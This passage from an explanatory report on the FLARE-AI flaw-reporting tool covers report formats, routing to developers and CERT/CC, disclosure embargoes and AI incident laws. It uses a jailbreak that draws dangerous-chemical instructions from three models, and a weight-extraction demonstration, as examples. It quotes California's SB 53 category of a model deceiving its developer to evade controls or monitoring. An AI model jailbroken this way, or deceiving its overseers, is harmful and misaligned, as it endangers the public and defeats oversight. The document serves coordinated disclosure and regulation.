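| Impacted stakeholders | Developers; organisations | Says who is affected |
| Classification | Real-world harm: true; malicious use: true | Records the answers from step 1 |
| Security aspect | An independent observer with ordinary query access, who found the flaw by testing | Describes the attack and its discovery |
| Evidence | The access required, an outline of the method, and a mention of code in supplementary materials | Helps recipients reproduce the flaw |
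| Disclosure | Intends to publish within 1 to 30 days; lists OpenAI and a general flaw database | Warns recipients of the timetable |

An engineer could learn from this report which features of the interface the attack needs, why the reporter considers the result a flaw, and what date to work towards. But much of the useful information is in free text. For example, although the format has optional fields for statistical evidence, the error of 10⁻⁴ is in the description, where a program that compares measurements would not find it.

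The system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description says that the reporter extracted the complete layer from ada and babbage, so anyone who searched the system field for ada would miss this report. The name "GPT-3.5-Turbo" also doesn't identify the exact version, since OpenAI served several dated versions under it. Developers had asked the team to keep ChatGPT, the programming interface and the testing page separate, but the system field groups them together. In this report, the evidence field does specify the programming interface.

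#### A research demonstration filed as an incident

The classification is the most doubtful part of the sample. The reporter was an outside observer who found the flaw by testing, and the file mentions no victim of an actual theft, yet it records that real-world harm has occurred. With both answers set to "true", the grid classifies the flaw as a security incident. "Vulnerability" would fit better, because the reporter had only shown what an attacker could do.

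The question in step 1 asks only about harm, but a policy violation is enough for an incident under the paper's definition. A researcher who breaks a company's rules without hurting anyone has therefore caused an incident, but would normally answer "no" on the form. The sample's answer still has some support, because extracting the weights may have violated OpenAI's terms, and one could argue that taking proprietary information harms property.

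The classification affects where the report goes. Reports of harm that has occurred are meant for incident databases, and reports of security vulnerabilities are meant for the CERT Coordination Center. If the form's designers can give a debatable answer in their own example, ordinary users will too. A simple check could catch many of these cases: the form could ask who was harmed when someone says that harm has occurred and later enters "testing" as the method of discovery.

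The labels don't match the four types either. The sample's report type contains "Real-World Incidents" and "Malicious Use", which isn't one of the four. A program that searched the report type for security incidents would find none, even though a later part of the same file has the type "SecurityIncident".

#### An older version of the form?

Several details suggest that the sample came from a prototype. It still uses "real-world", the wording that coordinators had criticised, and has one severity rating instead of two. It is dated only a few weeks after the consultation ended, so the team may not have finished its revisions. It also lists "documented" under impacts, although that isn't a kind of harm.

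The paper lists a reporter identifier as one of the six core fields, but it also makes contact details optional and says people can generate a report without identifying themselves. The same explanation might account for this contradiction, since the list of core fields may date from when contact details were compulsory. Or the identifier could be a code that doesn't reveal who the reporter is. The paper mentions scrambling identifiers irreversibly, though the sample has an ordinary email address in the author field. Longpre and colleagues don't reconcile the two statements. If the identifier is optional, their list has only five required fields. Someone who fears retaliation needs to know before starting a report whether they have to identify themselves.

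### Converting a report for other systems

The common format is meant to save reporters from retyping their findings for each recipient. Longpre and colleagues describe two-way conversions between FLARE-AI's reports and the formats of several other systems, and say that the conversions preserve meaning. They also acknowledge that recipients may want only some of the fields and may use different taxonomies. Information can be lost when a field in one format has no counterpart in the other.

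Severity is the main difficulty for the CVE catalogue. Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines separate judgements, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how badly confidentiality suffers, into a score from 0 to 10. FLARE-AI's severity rating is supposed to help fill in these judgements, but many combinations produce a "high" score, so they can't be worked out from that word alone. According to the paper, reports include fields for the attack vector and the privileges an attacker needs, but the sample has neither under those names. The nearest equivalent is a statement that the attacker can send queries to the model, so somebody would have to supply the rest.

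The answers on responsible factors are converted into entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software vulnerable. CWE-20, for example, covers programs that fail to check their input properly. The conversion can make a guess look more precise than it is. If a reporter guesses that a chatbot misbehaves because of poor input checks, the guess may appear as a CWE number, and an engineer may mistake it for a diagnosis. The attack in the sample is hard to classify under CWE-20, because the interface returned the kind of data it was designed to return.

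A report about a biased hiring model loses more information when it is put into a vulnerability format. Such a flaw also falls outside the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability. The scoring system doesn't cover harm to society, so the report loses its separate social rating. It may also lose the list of people affected, because vulnerability formats often describe only the technical flaw.

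AVID accepts reports of bias, and its format matches FLARE-AI's more closely. The paper maps harm categories to AVID's headings of security, ethics and performance, and the affected system to AVID's list of models. AVID's documentation page on *auxiliary classes* divides a problem's description into a class, a type and a text. But AVID's type depends on the strength of the evidence, while FLARE-AI's types depend on harm and intent. A converter can't derive AVID's type from FLARE-AI's, so it has to look for measurements elsewhere in the report. In the sample, these are in free text.

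AVID's options for the class are also an awkward fit. They are an AI Incident Database incident, an ATLAS case study, a CVE entry, an evaluation of a language model, and "undefined". A jailbreak that someone came across while using a chatbot would probably be classed as "undefined". The paper also maps severity and prevalence to AVID's scoring of vulnerabilities, but AVID has since paused adding vulnerability records.

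The CERT Coordination Center publishes machine-readable vulnerability notes in the Common Security Advisory Framework format. FLARE-AI's counterpart includes the disclosure timetable, the affected parties and the state of coordination. The center's form requires about twice as many fields as FLARE-AI's, so a minimal FLARE-AI report would leave many of them empty. Conversion errors should do less damage at the center than in an automatic import, because staff read the reports. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the staff can issue a CVE number and a vulnerability note for cases they accept.

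Keeping the original report is the best protection against these losses. Each JSON-LD file includes a copy of the plain JSON, so recipients who keep the whole file also keep the original report. Those who import only the converted fields can't recover what the conversion left out.

### The demo and its source code

FLARE-AI came out as a working demo. Zhu and colleagues describe the form, the downloadable report, the list of suggested recipients and delivery to a few organisations as available, and they invite people to submit test reports. The paper's technical appendix describes conversions to the CVE and AVID formats in the present tense, but the launch announcement doesn't mention them and the paper shows no converted report. For now, the conversions and a planned service that would pass news about a case back to the reporter are best treated as designs.

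The licence is also unclear. Longpre and colleagues call the tool free and open-source, and FLARE-AI's one-sentence project description also uses the term "open-source", but neither names a licence. Published code without a licence remains under ordinary copyright, so others generally have no right to modify and redistribute it. In June 2026, shortly before the launch, FLARE-AI's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and software, listed only one application, a flaw disclosure form from August 2025. It was marked "sleeping", meaning it had shut down after a period without visitors. The page linked to the newer form on FLARE-AI's own website. A hospital that wanted to run its own copy with a medical taxonomy would need to find the current code and check its licence first.

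## How one report reaches several recipients

By the last step of FLARE-AI's form, the reporter has stated which system misbehaves, what kind of flaw it has and whether anyone has been harmed. Software can use those answers to suggest who should get the report. But people need to stay with the case after the report arrives to get rival companies to fix the flaw by the same date and keep quiet about it until then.

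### How FLARE-AI chooses the recipients

Longpre and colleagues describe the routing as a set of rules, each based on a different part of the report:

- The affected system determines the developers. Selecting a Claude model adds Anthropic.
- The type of flaw determines the coordinator. Security vulnerabilities go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).
- Harm that has already occurred adds incident databases.
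- The type of impact determines the team inside a company, such as security, privacy, safeguards or user support.
- The jurisdiction can add a compliance team for that region.

Once the reporter has confirmed the list, the report goes to each recipient through an API (a direct connection between two organisations' software) or by email to the recipient's official address. The paper mentions dozens of possible recipients, but the demo that Zhu and colleagues released delivers to only a few of them, so the reporter has to send the downloaded file to the others.

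A researcher who knows the field can correct a bad suggestion, but an ordinary user probably can't, so many reports will go to whichever recipients the software has selected.

The rules work poorly for hazards. For example, a hiring model that gives women lower scores in a test has harmed nobody yet and isn't a security vulnerability, so no published rule adds a coordinator or a database to the recipients. The report goes only to the developer unless the reporter thinks of adding AVID.

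Transferable flaws are a bigger problem because they are the main reason for having the tool. Someone who has tried a jailbreak only on ChatGPT will select OpenAI's system, and nothing in the report will point to Google. Longpre and colleagues write that "universal" flaws trigger CERT/CC's process for cases with several companies, but they don't explain which answer on the form marks a flaw as universal. The closest field is prevalence, where "common" could mean common across systems or frequent within one. The routing saves reporters from filling in a form for each company, but they still have to find out which companies' systems have the flaw.

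### A jailbreak in three companies' models

In the earlier example, a researcher has tested a jailbreak on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and got instructions for a dangerous chemical out of all three. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the jailbreak, so FLARE-AI's form produces a vulnerability report. When the researcher selects the three systems, the form adds their developers as recipients, and it adds CERT/CC because of the type of flaw. It may not add AVID, because the rule for databases depends on harm that has occurred, so the researcher may have to tick AVID by hand.

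Without FLARE-AI, the researcher would fill in five forms. Longpre and colleagues counted the required fields in each:

| Form | Required fields |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 |
| Google | 8–9 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 |
| CERT/CC | 13 |
| AVID | 6 |
| All five | 36–37 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 |

The total could be higher because the Bugcrowd form may be the wrong one. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks and directs people to separate channels for safety problems. If this jailbreak belongs on the Report Content form, which has 6 to 9 required fields, the total would be 38 to 42.

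The drop from 36 fields to 6 overstates the work saved. Some of the 36 fields are repeats, such as the email address, and pasting an answer takes less time than writing it. More importantly, CERT/CC's form has questions about the version tested, the access an attacker needs and the tools the reporter used. A reporter who skips FLARE-AI's optional fields will still have to answer such questions later.

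The five recipients may then each send the researcher questions. If each asks two, the researcher has ten to answer, probably with some repetition. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up.

The developers may also hear about the jailbreak twice. If CERT/CC takes the case, it will contact the same three companies that received FLARE-AI's message, and the two messages may reach different departments. Partly to avoid such duplication, vulnerability coordinators asked Longpre's team for a field that lists where else the reporter has sent the report. An engineer could also match the messages by the report's identifier if CERT/CC passes it on.

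Sending the report to AVID on the same day as everyone else risks making the jailbreak public before any of the companies has blocked it. The paper's technical appendix proposes giving databases only public information and developers the full details. A simpler precaution is to leave AVID off the list and send it the downloaded file once the embargo ends. The researcher would have to remember to do this, since FLARE-AI keeps no copy to send later.

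A delivered report may also go unread. In May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, learned that keys to its own cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that nine notification emails went unanswered. Guillaume Valadon, the researcher who found the keys, also tried CISA's disclosure platform, but it was for vulnerabilities in other organisations' products, and the agency finally heard of the problem from a journalist. Two months later CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge reports, ideally within two or three business days, and to keep them separate from customer support. Even a better report from FLARE-AI will go unread if an AI company doesn't monitor its reporting inbox.

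### What happens to a report in VINCE

CERT/CC manages its cases on a web platform called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Carnegie Mellon University says that its AI Security Incident Response Team and CERT/CC's staff review the reports VINCE receives from FLARE-AI. If they think a case warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Vendors are the companies that supply a product, and integrators build other companies' technology into their own.

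According to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*, a new report gets a number and the status "pending", and staff can ask the reporter questions on the platform. They check the report and decide whether to accept it. If they do, the case becomes "open" and they add the companies concerned. An older CERT/CC guide, *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, warns that staff may turn down valid reports because the flaw isn't severe enough or they lack the time.

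The companies and the reporter then share one discussion, and all of them can read the original report. In the jailbreak case, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would see the same evidence and could compare fixes, if they were willing to do that in front of competitors. Before CERT/CC publishes its vulnerability note, which is its public notice about the flaw, the coordinators usually send the participants a draft to comment on.

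Reporters need a VINCE account to take part in a case. According to CERT/CC's *For Reporters*, they can create one after submitting a report, but only with the email address given in the report. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional, so a reporter who leaves the address blank would presumably be unable to join the case later. Reporters can avoid this by using a pseudonym and a disposable address, because VINCE shows the other participants only a display name.

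Each company states whether it is affected, unaffected or doesn't know. Under the definitions in CERT/CC's *For Vendors*, a company whose product had the flaw should answer "affected" even if it has since fixed the flaw or has decided not to fix it. For example, Google couldn't properly answer "unaffected" just because a new filter had blocked the jailbreak the week before. The published note would then show which companies' models had the same flaw, a record that would be very useful for AI. But companies can still answer "unknown", and by default only the coordinators see the answers before publication.

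The flaw may also get a CVE number. If the CVE programme has authorised a vendor to number flaws in its own products, CERT/CC prefers to let the vendor do so. CERT/CC assigns the number itself if no affected vendor has that authority, if the vendors decline, or if several vendors are involved and it is unclear which should assign it. The jailbreak seems to meet the last two conditions, but CERT/CC numbers only eligible vulnerabilities, and a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text may not qualify.

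On 17 September 2026, after FLARE-AI came out, CISA moved from VINCE to its own platform, VINCE-NT. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) describes the new platform as offering better support for cases with several parties. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people can still use the original VINCE to reach CERT/CC, but after 17 November all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT. The connection Carnegie Mellon describes is between FLARE-AI and the original VINCE, so a reporter who wants CISA to act shouldn't rely on the copy that goes to CERT/CC. When VINCE was new, CERT/CC (2020) warned that using many separate coordination platforms would not scale well and called for a global standard to connect them.

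### Sending copies and coordinating a response

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as a process in which people keep asking who else they should tell, until the answer is no one. FLARE-AI helps answer that question once, on the day of the report, but the answer can change, and sending more copies on the first day doesn't replace the coordination needed later. For example, Google's engineers might work out in the second week why the jailbreak succeeds and realise that it probably affects several open models too. Somebody would then have to tell the makers of those models, bring them into the agreement about secrecy, and perhaps move the publication date to give them time.

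Allen Householder of CERT/CC designed Vultron, a protocol for coordinating a report among several recipients. *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) models each participant in a case with three finite automata. A finite automaton is a model of a process that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. One automaton tracks the participant's handling of the report, another tracks the embargo, and the third tracks the state of the case.

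In the jailbreak example, Anthropic might have accepted the report, agreed to a date and built a filter while Google was still checking the report and OpenAI was asking for two more weeks. A coordinator with only an email thread would have to work out each company's status from the messages. If each company's software followed Vultron, it could notify the others when that company's status changed.

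Vultron is a set of functions for other tools to adopt, and CERT/CC says it isn't meant to be a product. Longpre and colleagues discuss it as background but don't list it among the systems FLARE-AI's reports can work with. FLARE-AI could supply the report that opens a Vultron case, but it couldn't run the case without giving up its stateless design, because the protocol consists largely of tracking states. Vultron's documentation also covers how people should behave, since a company can follow the message format perfectly and still refuse every date the others propose.

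### Who sets the embargo

Under Vultron, CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines an embargo as an informal agreement among the participants in a case. They can propose, accept or reject dates, but nobody can impose an embargo. FLARE-AI's form records when the reporter plans to publish, and its planned format for CISA can include an embargo request. Both are only proposals, so a company that receives the report and doesn't answer hasn't agreed to either.

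Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC sets its own publication date, 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later after negotiation. Its older overview counts the 45 days from the first attempt to contact the vendor, which could be a different day for each company.

A reporter who sends the same report to five recipients can face several disclosure deadlines at once. The reporter may have chosen "1 to 30 days" on the form, while CERT/CC allows 45 days and a company may expect the 90 days that Nasr's team gave OpenAI over the ChatGPT leak. If CERT/CC accepts the case, all the recipients can use its date. If it declines, or if the flaw is unrelated to security, the reporter has to negotiate a date with each company alone.

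#### Transluce's two sets of rules

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, dated 27 August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws and treats some flaws as unsuited to an embargo. A flaw counts as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, people widely agree that it is undesirable, attackers could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific, feasible technical fix exists. Transluce generally tells the developers first and publishes within 60 days, unless it agrees on a longer period with a developer that is making an honest effort. If the flaw may transfer to other systems, Transluce may also tell other developers and the platforms that host the affected systems.

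For behavioural flaws, such as flattery, manipulation and bad responses to people in mental distress, Transluce decides case by case whether to give any advance notice. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the company is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Keeping quiet about a chatbot that encourages delusions gives little protection, because there is no attacker to exploit the details, and users who know about the problem can choose a safer product.

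This distinction is sensible, and FLARE-AI would benefit from a similar one. Its questions about harm and malicious use already collect some of the information a reporter would need to decide on an embargo, but under the published rules, the answers only determine who receives the report.

Transluce's policy classifies universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but they often don't meet its requirement that a specific fix exist, because blocking one prompt seldom removes the underlying weakness. OpenAI's CVE policy classifies the same jailbreaks as safety issues. The three companies in the example could receive identical reports and disagree about whether an embargo is appropriate.

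#### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI proposed a different arrangement in October 2026, after a two-month effort to fix critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites. The proposal concerns vulnerabilities in widely used software, many of which AI models now find. It doesn't cover flaws in the models themselves, but it deals with the same difficulty of warning many organisations without warning attackers. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

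1. The software's maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Some affected organisations get a head start, for example to adapt the fix to an older version.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
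5. After the fix comes out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

How early an organisation receives the report depends on its role in protecting others, how much time it needs and how well it can keep a secret. Each organisation gets only the details its work requires, and the maintainers make the final decision.

OpenAI's plan puts the software's maintainers in charge, while Transluce, as the finder, keeps the decision for itself. That partly explains why Transluce sets a 60-day limit and OpenAI is still asking for views on how long the wait should be. A finder needs a deadline to press a slow company, but maintainers already working on a fix have less need of one.

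The three-company jailbreak has no single group of maintainers. Anthropic can't decide when Google's customers should hear about a flaw in Google's model, so a neutral coordinator would have to take the maintainers' place. The report would still go out in stages, first to the three developers and CERT/CC, then to the companies whose products depend on the models, and finally to AVID. FLARE-AI has a single sending step, so to follow this order the reporter would have to keep the file and send it again at each stage.

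### When someone publishes early

The PHP case also shows how an embargo can break. The maintainers had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and they moved the release up to the 21st, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The fixes were nearly ready after two months' work, but the maintainers would have had nothing to release if the details had leaked in the second week.

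For many AI flaws, the affected companies would be in that worse position throughout the embargo, because they may have no real fix to release early. If the jailbreak leaked from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would immediately be at risk too. All three would probably rush out filters and keep working on the underlying weakness while the jailbreak was publicly known.

A filter can also reveal the flaw, because anyone can notice when a chatbot starts refusing a request that worked the day before. The first of the three companies to protect its users may therefore tip off people who then try the same trick on the other two, so the companies need to agree on when to switch on their filters as well as when to publish. OpenAI's plan allows the timetable to change if a public patch reveals too much, if there is a leak or an attack, or if delays in fixing the flaw put users at greater risk.

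Breaking an informal agreement carries no automatic penalty, but coordinators can leave a company out of later cases, which matters if it wants early warnings. In VINCE, they can immediately tell all the participants that the information is public. FLARE-AI doesn't record who received a report, so the reporter would have to write to each recipient again.

### How deployers find out

Many people use AI models through other companies' products. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from an airline's booking assistant knows the airline but not the model behind the assistant. The customer can select "unknown" on FLARE-AI's form, but then the rule that picks the developer can't identify one. The airline is unlikely to receive the report either, because the list of recipients consists of AI developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. Telling the airline directly is the most practical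 course, since it knows its supplier. CERT/CC could also try to identify the supplier if it took the case, but it too would have to start with the airline.

The opposite problem arises when a researcher knows the model but not the products that use it. A jailbreak that works on three leading models may affect thousands of companies, and no outsider has a list of them. Each developer knows its direct customers because it bills them, so it is the obvious party to warn them. But a warning sent to thousands of customers will not stay secret for long. OpenAI's criteria suggest a compromise in which the developer first tells a small number of deployers that protect many users or need time to prepare, then tells the rest when a fix is available. If the developer can block the jailbreak for all its customers at once, most of them may not need a warning.

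VINCE has two arrangements that help well-connected deployers. A company that hears about a case from a participant can ask CERT/CC to add it to the case. A vendor can also add a partner's email address to its contact details so the partner gets the same notices. The maker of a code editor built on Claude, for example, could ask Anthropic to do this. Both require the deployer to know whom to ask, so a small firm that bought its chatbot from a contractor will probably learn of the flaw from the public note.

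Deployers of open models are even harder to identify, because people can download the models without the developer knowing who is using them. The platforms that host the downloads can put a warning on the model's page, so Transluce has good reason to include them among those it may notify. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to address flaws that spread through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), API connections or shared training data. FLARE-AI currently has no published method for identifying a model's deployers.

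### Status updates without a stored report

The paper's technical appendix describes several functions that seem to require stored data. Recipients could retrieve, filter and bulk-export reports, and send status updates to the reporter and the coordinators. But FLARE-AI is stateless, so a program that retrieves last month's jailbreak reports would have to get them from somewhere else.

One way to reconcile the two is to let recipients store the reports. CERT/CC's *VINCE API* already gives logged-in participants a list of their cases, with the status and due date of each. If the three developers and AVID offered the same, the researcher's own software could collect updates from all five, and FLARE-AI wouldn't have to store anything. However, each recipient could search only the reports it had received, so nobody could look for patterns across all of them.

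Passing updates back through FLARE-AI is harder. If it scrambles reporters' identifiers irreversibly, as the appendix proposes, it could recognise a second report from the same person but couldn't write to them. To forward an update, it would need to keep the reporter's real address, or reporters would have to come back and check on their report using its number. The sample report's identifier is a web address on FLARE-AI's own site, but it may be only a name, with no copy of the report stored there.

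The paper describes FLARE-AI as stateless "by default", which allows for an optional data store. Storing only report numbers, contact addresses and the latest status would be enough for updates, and would be much less useful to attackers than a collection of full reports. It would still show who had reported something, which could discourage people who fear retaliation from reporting. Longpre and colleagues don't say which of these designs they intend.

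## How reports reach regulators

FLARE-AI can help a flaw report reach several companies, but it does little to get it to a regulator. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination, not compliance. It doesn't format reports for national authorities or for the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. They add that several recipients have their own channels for forwarding reports to the right authority.

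A better export format would only partly change this, because laws on AI incidents make companies responsible for reporting. Someone who finds a flaw can choose whether to tell a regulator, but the company behind the system may have to report it within days and can be fined if it doesn't.

### When an outsider's report starts the clock

The legal deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, which can happen through an outside report. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to stop taking his medicine and he ends up in intensive care. On 3 March, his sister sends the conversation to the developer through FLARE-AI. If the developer has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it must tell the AI Office within 15 days of becoming aware of its model's part in such harm, so the sister's report could create a deadline of 18 March.

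The developer might argue that it became aware only when an employee read the report or confirmed the facts. Proof of delivery would strengthen the sister's position. FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report, so she should save the file and any acknowledgement.

The code also expects companies to look for incidents. It suggests methods such as checking news coverage, social media, research papers and incident databases, and telling users and other outsiders how to report. A record in the AI Incident Database could therefore reach a regulator through the developer, even if nobody sent the developer a report.

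Most flaws found in testing will not have to be reported to a regulator, because the laws now in force mainly cover harm that has occurred. A developer that receives a report of a vulnerability or a hazard can usually fix it or ignore it without telling a regulator. There are a few exceptions, such as theft of the model itself, which is reportable under the EU code.

Outsiders can also approach some authorities directly. Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. California's law requires the state to give the public a way to report the most serious incidents. In both cases the outsider has to describe an event or breach that the law covers, and a FLARE-AI report doesn't include a legal argument that the law applies.

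### Who must report, and by when

The table lists four duties in the EU and the US. "Systemic risk" is the EU's label for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's "frontier developers" are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

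| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | A national authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days | 2 August 2025 |
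| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

### Article 73 and its postponement

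Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance also covers systems that "may cause" such harm. The Act's definition doesn't include those words, so a company that finds a hazard in testing has a good argument that it doesn't have to report it.

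The duty falls on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on OpenAI's model is the provider of that tool. The Act uses "deployer" only for the employer that uses the tool. An employer that identifies a serious incident must inform the start-up immediately, and then the authorities.

Article 73 has little effect for now. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter and took effect with most of the Act on 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk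 systems, and no system is legally high-risk until the postponed rules apply. The duty to report therefore probably starts when those rules apply.

The rules on high-risk systems won't apply to a hiring tool that a company puts on the market before December 2027, unless the company later changes the design significantly. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the company has until August 2030 to comply, even without such changes. A biased tool already in use could therefore go on rejecting women in 2028 without anyone having to report it under Article 73.

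The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems made by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or the Claude app, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. A start-up that uses another company's model still reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. If two hiring tools share a flaw from the same underlying model, their providers could therefore report to different authorities, depending on who built each tool.

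The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on a form for Article 73 reports. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but both documents predate the postponement. The guidance must also cover companies that report the same event under other laws. A&O Shearman, another law firm, gives the example of banks, which already report major computer failures under a separate EU law. They would file an additional report under the AI Act only when an incident affects fundamental rights, such as when a model discriminates between loan applicants.

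#### A ban that makes outside reports matter sooner

The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that, besides purpose-built "nudifier" apps, the ban covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against them.

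A good flaw report shows, among other things, that the flaw can be reproduced. The European Union's text requires safeguards to let the provider correct misuse that others have reported. A provider that did nothing about a clear report would find it hard to argue that its safeguards were adequate. The duty to fix the flaw doesn't depend on a serious incident, so an outsider's report can have legal weight before anyone files an incident report.

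A person who gets no answer from the provider can complain under Article 85. The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. It may use its powers in response to a complaint about a system it supervises, even before it opens a formal investigation, but it doesn't have to. The AI Office must answer within four months when a national authority asks it to look into a case, but the new articles set no such deadline for complaints from the public.

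### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU already requires providers of the most capable models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the relevant part of Article 55. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026. The duty is tied to the model, so it can apply even when the harm happened in another company's product.

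The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model's weights); 10 days for a death; and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

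Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, but it must still comply with Article 55 if it has a model with systemic risk. According to the Omnibus, such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a company has complied with the law.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports that follows the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise against reporting, but it doesn't protect the company if an investigation shows that it broke the law.

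### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 is the earliest of the three state laws and covers a narrower range of harm than the EU's rules. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
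- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model giving expert-level help with chemical weapons or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The chatbot that persuaded a man to stop taking his medicine would fall far below this threshold. Only the last kind of critical safety incident can occur without injury or damage, and outsiders are unlikely to see it because it happens between a model and its developer.

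New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gives them 15 days, but the two periods start at different points. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025, her office described the 72 hours as running from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days run from discovery. If an outside report arrives on Monday and the company takes two weeks to confirm it, New York's deadline may therefore fall after California's. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that New York has opened registration for large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

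Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Under all these laws, an authority can't easily tell when a company has failed to report. Audits could help, because an auditor with access to a developer's reporting inbox could compare what outsiders sent in with what the developer told the state.

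Congress could override some of these duties. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte issued a discussion draft that would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. The draft would also stop states from making their own laws on the development of frontier models but let them regulate models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. How much of the state incident rules would survive depends on whether courts treat incident reporting as part of development or deployment.

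### A voluntary bill and a mandatory one

Two other federal bills from June 2026 take opposite approaches. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would create a voluntary programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). U.S. House records list Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer as its sponsors.

Like the FLARE-AI paper, the bill does not require malicious intent or harm for something to count as a flaw. A hiring model's failure on a bias test would therefore count before any employer used the model. The EU and Californian incident rules would not cover the failure at that stage.

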